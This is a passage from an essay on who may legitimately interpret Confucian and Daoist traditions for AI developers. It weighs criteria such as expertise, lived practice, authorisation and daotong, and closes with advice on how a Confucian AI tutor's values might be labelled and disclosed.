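Political limits affect what Chinese authors write. A Beijing research centre for Xi Jinping Thought supported Li Mi's (2021) *人工智能的民生伦理审视* ("AI and the ethics of people's livelihood"), which argues that AI causes many ills under capitalism and can do good under Chinese socialism. This example shows what sponsors reward, but it does not prove that anyone censored opposing arguments. Still, none of the Confucian articles in Hou's survey applies the duty of remonstrance to the government's own use of AI. Dellios and Ferguson do so in English, so people who read only Chinese also miss part of the debate.

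### A point that English readers would get wrong

People who read only English could easily conclude that Chinese philosophers see nothing special about humans. Di Toro quotes Song's introduction to *Intelligence and Wisdom*, in which Song attributes a "strong non-anthropocentrism" to the main Chinese schools and links it to China's relatively open attitude to AI. Di Toro repeats the idea in her conclusion, and Seok includes it in his summary of the Confucian approach.

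Scholars writing in Chinese disagree about this. Peng Guoxiang agrees with Song, but the speakers at Guiyang defended a line between people and machines. They could have cited the *Xunzi*, which calls humans the noblest creatures under heaven. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang thinks a superintelligent AI would so endanger humanity's place in the world that he wants developers to build a self-destruct program into it.

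Some English-language sources do warn against this mistake. Song's article in Noema reports that many Chinese philosophers are deeply concerned about human autonomy, and Di Toro describes the Confucian scholar Gan Chunsong's fear that learning from machines would destroy the bond between teacher and pupil. Bell and Wang rank machines below people, though largely on Marxist grounds. A careful reader of these sources would learn that Chinese thinkers worry about AI, but not that Confucians disagree about whether humans have a special status.

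The error could affect a chatbot's answers. Suppose a user asks whether a Confucian would let an AI system overrule a doctor. A chatbot that had learned only the English account might answer that Confucianism does not place humans above other beings, and treat the question as one of harmony between partners. Dong Ping would want the answer to start from the patient's dignity and the doctor's responsibility for her.

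## What would make an interpreter legitimate

A developer who has read Peng Guoxiang and Fu Changzhen as well as Vallor and Wong still has to decide whose account to follow. Seven things might give an interpreter a claim to be followed: expertise, lived practice, independence from anyone who stands to gain, openness to correction, recognition by adherents, accountability to them, and authorised transmission.

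Universities judge interpreters by their expertise. Outsiders cannot assess that expertise themselves, so a company whose staff can't read classical Chinese has to trust degrees that other experts award and journals that other experts edit. Revivalists look instead for lived practice, a criterion that Xunzi and the *Analects* support. But nobody can inspect another person's self-cultivation, and lifelong Confucians still disagree with one another.

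Courts require judges to be independent, so they may not hear a case in which they have an interest. Few interpreters would meet a strict version of this rule. Professors gain reputations and priests earn fees, and anyone who has spent much time on Confucianism probably has something to gain from it.

Openness to correction is a scholarly habit with a Confucian precedent. In *Analects* 7.31 Confucius tells an official that a certain duke understood ritual. The official then points out to a disciple that the duke had married a woman of his own clan, which ritual forbade. When Confucius hears this, he says he is lucky, because whenever he makes a mistake someone is sure to notice. The criterion works for claims that anyone can check, but it works badly for the Zuni, whose initiates cannot invite corrections from people with no right to hear what they know.

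### Recognition and answerability

Political theorists have studied the two criteria that involve a tradition's own adherents. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), Michael Saward argues that representation is a claim that someone makes and others accept, dispute or ignore, with or without an election. If an AI company announces that a professor in Beijing has advised it on Confucian values, then in Saward's terms the company is the maker of the claim and the professor is its subject. The object is "Confucians" as the company pictures them, the referent is the actual Confucians in Seoul, Jakarta and Qufu, and the audience is whoever reads the announcement.

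Saward insists that a group as its representative describes it (the "object") is never identical with the actual people (the "referent"). A Confucian in Jakarta can therefore "read back" a claim to speak for Confucians and answer, in Saward's words, "who are you to tell me what I want?" But the claim may also silence her, since a company that has already consulted one Confucian may see no need to ask another.

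In *Fragments of equality in representative politics* (2016), Saward proposes that a claim to represent people has democratic legitimacy if the appropriate group keeps accepting it in conditions where its members could freely refuse. Acceptance is much weaker evidence where refusal is risky. By this test, Singaporean families' decisions not to choose Confucian Ethics are better evidence than applause at a state forum in Qufu. The test is hard to apply to Confucianism, though, because someone must first decide who belongs to the appropriate group, and even counts of Confucians in South Korea differ enormously.

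In *Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that an audience can make someone a group's spokesperson without the group's consent. Several audiences, including President Theodore Roosevelt and W. E. B. Du Bois, treated the educator Booker T. Washington as speaking for Black Americans, and this was enough to give him the role. An audience does this when it attributes one person's words to the whole group, treats that person as a credible source on what the group wants, relies on their testimony about it, or invites them to stand in for the group. An AI company could quickly do all of these things.

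Salkin thinks an audience may treat someone this way only if it has concluded that he is willing and probably knows enough, that the group has authorised him or would, and that the audience can answer any standing objection to using him. She admits these conditions are hard to meet. A Confucian professor might easily convince the company that he is knowledgeable and willing, but nobody could say whether Confucians would authorise him.

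Authorisation matters most when a guest might make concessions for a group. On Salkin's account, only a representative the group has authorised can do this. A Zhengyi priest could explain to a company why a talisman needs an ordained maker, but he could not agree on other priests' behalf, without their authorisation, that an image generator may produce talismans.

Salkin also argues that representatives of oppressed or marginalised groups have a duty to consult those groups, be transparent with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. A guest who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, as many of Anthropic's did, will find it hard to be transparent.

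In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021), Salkin discusses people who become spokespeople against their will or without knowing it. A scholar whose article a chatbot cites as "the Confucian view" could be one of them. Salkin holds that such people sometimes have a duty to disavow the role, but can reject that duty if it would burden them too much. Since no scholar could correct every chatbot that misuses her work, most of the responsibility would fall on the companies that run them.

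### The transmission of the Way

Traditions also have their own criteria. A Zhengyi priest asks whether another priest holds a register. The best-known Confucian criterion is *daotong*, the transmission of the Way, under which a teacher must belong to the line that received the true teaching.

The idea of a line of transmission developed over about fifteen hundred years. *Mencius* ends by tracing the teaching from the sage kings Yao and Shun down to Confucius, with gaps of five hundred years between sages, and leaves open whether anyone will inherit it. Around 800 CE the official and essayist Han Yu used this history against Buddhism and Daoism. He argued that "humanity" and "rightness" have definite meanings, while "the Way" is an empty term that other teachers had filled with their own meanings. In Almost Island's *The Original Way*, a translation of his essay, he dismisses Laozi's account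 of the Way as "no more than the words of one man". The true Way, he wrote, had passed from Yao to Shun and through the early kings to Confucius and Mencius, and the transmission had stopped when Mencius died. He wanted the state to return monks and priests to lay life and burn their books.

Han Yu also says in *On the Teacher*, which Shih Shun Liu translated in 1977, that he will learn from anyone who learned the Way before him, whatever their rank or age, because "where the Way is, there is my teacher". Under this standard, someone still has to judge who has the Way.

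In 1085 the philosopher Cheng Yi wrote that his dead brother, Cheng Hao, born fourteen centuries after Mencius, had recovered the teaching lost after Mencius from the surviving classics. A person could therefore join the line of transmission by reading, without having met anyone in it. Zhu Xi, who had studied the brothers' teaching, gave the idea its classic form in 1189, in his preface to the *Doctrine of the Mean*, where he also set out what the sages had passed on. In his account, Yao told Shun to hold fast to the mean, and Shun expanded this for his successor into sixteen characters that contrast the precarious human mind with the subtle mind of the Way. The teaching then came down to Confucius, Mencius and, after a long gap, the Cheng brothers. Zhu Xi implied that he was next in the line.

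The line left out Xunzi and every other Confucian for more than a thousand years after Mencius, and Zhu Xi's followers also used it against his contemporaries. His main critic, Lu Jiuyuan, said that he too had found the teaching by reading *Mencius*, the same kind of claim Cheng Yi had made for his brother. But the official history of the Song dynasty, finished in 1345, gave Zhu Xi's line a special section and put Lu among the ordinary Confucians. Political power had a lot to do with this. The court condemned Zhu Xi's teaching as false in the 1190s, reversed that judgment after his death, and gave him a place in the Confucius temple in 1241.

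In the seventeenth century the scholar Yan Ruoqu showed that the chapter containing the sixteen characters was a forgery, written centuries after Confucius. Part of the formula does come from an older source, the *Xunzi*, whose author was left out of the line. In the twentieth century Mou Zongsan redrew the line so that Zhu Xi belonged to a side branch. A developer who wanted to use *daotong* to choose an interpreter would first have to choose between Zhu Xi's version and Mou's.

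### A continuing argument

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's account of tradition helps to explain why nobody has managed to fix the line. In *After Virtue* (1981) he described a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about what is good in the tradition itself. On this view, Zhu Xi and Lu Jiuyuan were carrying on Confucianism when they quarrelled over how to inherit it, and nobody can end the argument while the tradition is alive.

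Even on this view, not every opinion counts as a contribution to a tradition. MacIntyre thought that outsiders have to learn a tradition almost as they would a first language, and that a tradition can fail by its own standards when it meets problems it cannot solve. As a Catholic, he also thought that authority and argument were compatible.

Jiang Qing would object that the sages' books are not up for debate, but he has had to argue that point with other Confucians. A better objection is that MacIntyre's description suits people who write. A daughter who cooks for the harvest rite as her mother did passes something on without arguing about it. MacIntyre's word "embodied" partly answers this, because a family that stops frying food for the rite has taken a position on what the rite requires, even if nobody says so.

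### How the claimants compare

The table compares the six kinds of claimant on the seven criteria. The column for states describes China, and an elected government would do better on answerability.

| | Academics | Revivalists | States | Ordained priests | Popular authors | Community bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Lived practice | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
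| Independence | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Openness to correction | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Recognition by adherents | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Answerability | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Authorised transmission | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |

Some academics practise the tradition they study, as the ordained scholar Louis Komjathy does, but their profession does not require it. Adherents look up to a few academics, as Wang Caigui's students look up to Mou Zongsan. Academics' independence varies with their employer.

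Jiang Qing knows the classics well, but the restaurant owner who preached in Shenzhen may not have known them well. Revivalists' followers recognise them as interpreters, but other Confucians often don't. Zhou Beichen can cite his seven years under Jiang as a source of authority, though it is less clear who authorised Jiang. Many classics schools now explain the texts as well as having children recite them, perhaps in response to criticism, but a teacher who puts the sages beyond ordinary judgement has little reason to accept correction.

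A government can hire expertise, as China does when it gives Chen Lai a platform. Nobody can tell how widely Chinese Confucians accept the Party's version of Confucianism, because rejecting it publicly is risky.

Daoist priests know liturgies that most professors have never read, but they don't need to know how people used a word in 300 BCE. A master or an association can discipline a priest, but the families who pay for funerals can only hire someone else. Priests can discuss the *Daodejing* with anyone, but they cannot let outsiders correct a secret manual.

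Stephen Mitchell, who wrote a popular English version of the Tao Te Ching, trained for many years in Zen rather than Daoism. Some readers call themselves Daoists because of books like his, and ruling that they are not real adherents would assume an answer to the question of who can speak for Daoism. Reviewers can publicly correct a popular author, but the book usually keeps selling unchanged.

Elected council members may know less about a people's teachings than the elders who learned them from their own elders, so the council's expertise and its place in the line of transmission are both doubtful. A council that needs money may find it hard to refuse a developer who offers some. The people can correct their council by voting, but outsiders cannot check a teaching they are not allowed to hear.

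### Criteria that conflict

No claimant meets every criterion, and some of the criteria conflict. Suppose an official of Indonesia's Confucian council came to think that Heaven in the *Analects* is not a personal God. He could lose his post for saying so, because the council's members worship Heaven as God. A philologist in Leiden could publish the same conclusion without that risk, since no Confucian can dismiss her, but she is also free to ignore what Confucians tell her. An interpreter who is more answerable to a community is therefore less independent of it, and a developer who wants both qualities will need two people.

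Authorised transmission similarly conflicts with openness. A priest who published his master's manuals so that scholars could check them would break the terms on which he received them.

Saward describes a related tension between authorisation and authenticity. Official backing gives a speaker standing, but people may trust her more without it. He cites Sarah Maddison's research on a series of national Aboriginal bodies in Australia, whose standing suffered from the start partly because the government had created and funded them. A "Confucian council" created and funded by an AI company would probably have the same problem, whoever sat on it.

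### Four different tasks

Because no one meets all the criteria, a developer should ask what it needs an interpreter to do. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019) distinguishes representing someone by acting for them, as a lawyer does for a client, from representing them as something, as a painter might portray a duke as a hero whether or not he agrees. Acting for people requires their authorisation, while a portrayal needs to be accurate.

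*ArGen* sketches a Confucian AI tutor that would illustrate the difference. The tutor would earn rewards for a patient, encouraging tone, which stands for *ren*, and would follow rules about how it and a pupil of a given age should address each other, which stand for *li*. Suppose a company built it for schools in Seoul and Jakarta, and a girl asked whether she may contradict her teacher.

Reporting what a text says is a portrayal, which requires expertise and openness to correction but not a vote. For example, *Analects* 15.36 says that where *ren* is concerned, one need not give way even to one's teacher, and Zhu Xi's commentary reads it that way. A tutor whose rules for *li* taught only deference would therefore be misreporting the book.

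Describing what adherents believe is also a portrayal, but of living people, so it needs surveys and interviews. In *Lessons from li*, the bioethicists Nancy Jecker and Roger Yat-nork Chung recognise part of this problem. They quote an account of Chinese nurses who were taught to treat patients as brothers and sisters, and note that this does not show that the nurses did so or would endorse the idea if asked. But they support their own claim that families still pass on Confucian values by quoting another scholar. They also consider the objections that East Asia is diverse and that contrasts between cultures reinforce stereotypes. They reply that they are working at a high level of abstraction and leaving out nuances. That is a reasonable defence of a general proposal for how bioethicists should treat one another's values, but it would not excuse an AI tutor that told a girl in Seoul what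 Koreans believe.

Anyone who consents to the use of a group's material is acting for the group. If the company wanted to train the tutor on a school's recorded lessons or a congregation's hymns, it would need permission from whoever has authority over that material, just as it needs a people's consent to use Indigenous knowledge. A professor's opinion that the hymns are authentic would not count as permission.

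Anyone who certified the tutor as "Confucian" would be describing Confucianism and also implying that Confucians accept the description. That would take expertise, authorisation that covers Seoul as well as Jakarta, and acceptance by rival schools, and no person or body has all three.

Kosher food is certified without a church. Competing agencies put their own marks on packets, and shoppers choose which to trust. This works partly because each mark identifies its certifier and partly because inspectors can check ingredients and kitchens. A chatbot would be harder to certify this way because it gives a different answer to every question, so an inspector could only sample its answers. Indonesia's council could reasonably tell its own members that it had tested the tutor and found it suitable for their classes, but the company should not use that to claim that the tutor is Confucian.

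### What a developer can do

A developer can start by naming the interpreter. Kapil Madan does this for *ArGen*, whose rules he calls only one interpretation. He writes that he grew up with Dharmic philosophies in India, has no academic credentials in religion or philosophy, and does not represent the views of any community. He adds that a real product would need principles from a formal, collaborative process.

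A product's label can mislead users even when a paper explains what it means. Madan tested his rules on a medical assistant, and his "Dharma" score measures whether it keeps to medicine. Training raised the score by 70.9 per cent, and in one test the trained model discussed a user's persistent cough but declined to give advice about a phone plan. Keeping to medicine is useful, but someone who saw only the score might think the model had become more righteous. The explanation should appear where users will see it, and the label should say "keeps to medical questions".

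The developer should also state which school its system follows. Parents learn far more from "a tutor that follows Zhu Xi's commentary" than from "a Confucian tutor", and a teacher who prefers Wang Yangming will know what to object to.

Next, it should invite a rival and publish the disagreement. In 1181, Zhu Xi asked his rival Lu Jiuyuan to lecture at his academy, the White Deer Grotto. Lu spoke on *Analects* 4.16, about righteousness and profit, and Zhu Xi had the lecture carved in stone. A company could ask a critic of its chosen interpreter to review the tutor's answers, pay her regardless of what she concludes, and print her objections beside its reply. In *What's going on in representation*, Saward recommends asking what the people described by a claim think of it, and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims. Pupils and parents could respond through a public address for complaints,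 if someone reads them.

The obvious objection is that all this would turn every answer into a list. A girl who wants to know whether to speak up in class tomorrow does not need the views of Zhu Xi, Lu Jiuyuan, Mou Zongsan and the Indonesian council. A list can also let a chatbot avoid responsibility, since it can report four opinions without giving any advice.

The objection is right about bad disclosure, but a chatbot can give one answer and say whose it is. It might tell her that, on Zhu Xi's reading, she may disagree with her teacher about what is right but should do so courteously. It would need to mention a rival reading only if that reading would lead her to act differently, and could leave the others for follow-up questions. If she had said she belonged to an Indonesian congregation, it could begin with that congregation's teaching. The company would still decide which disagreements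 matter, and the critic who reviewed the tutor could tell it which ones it had missed.
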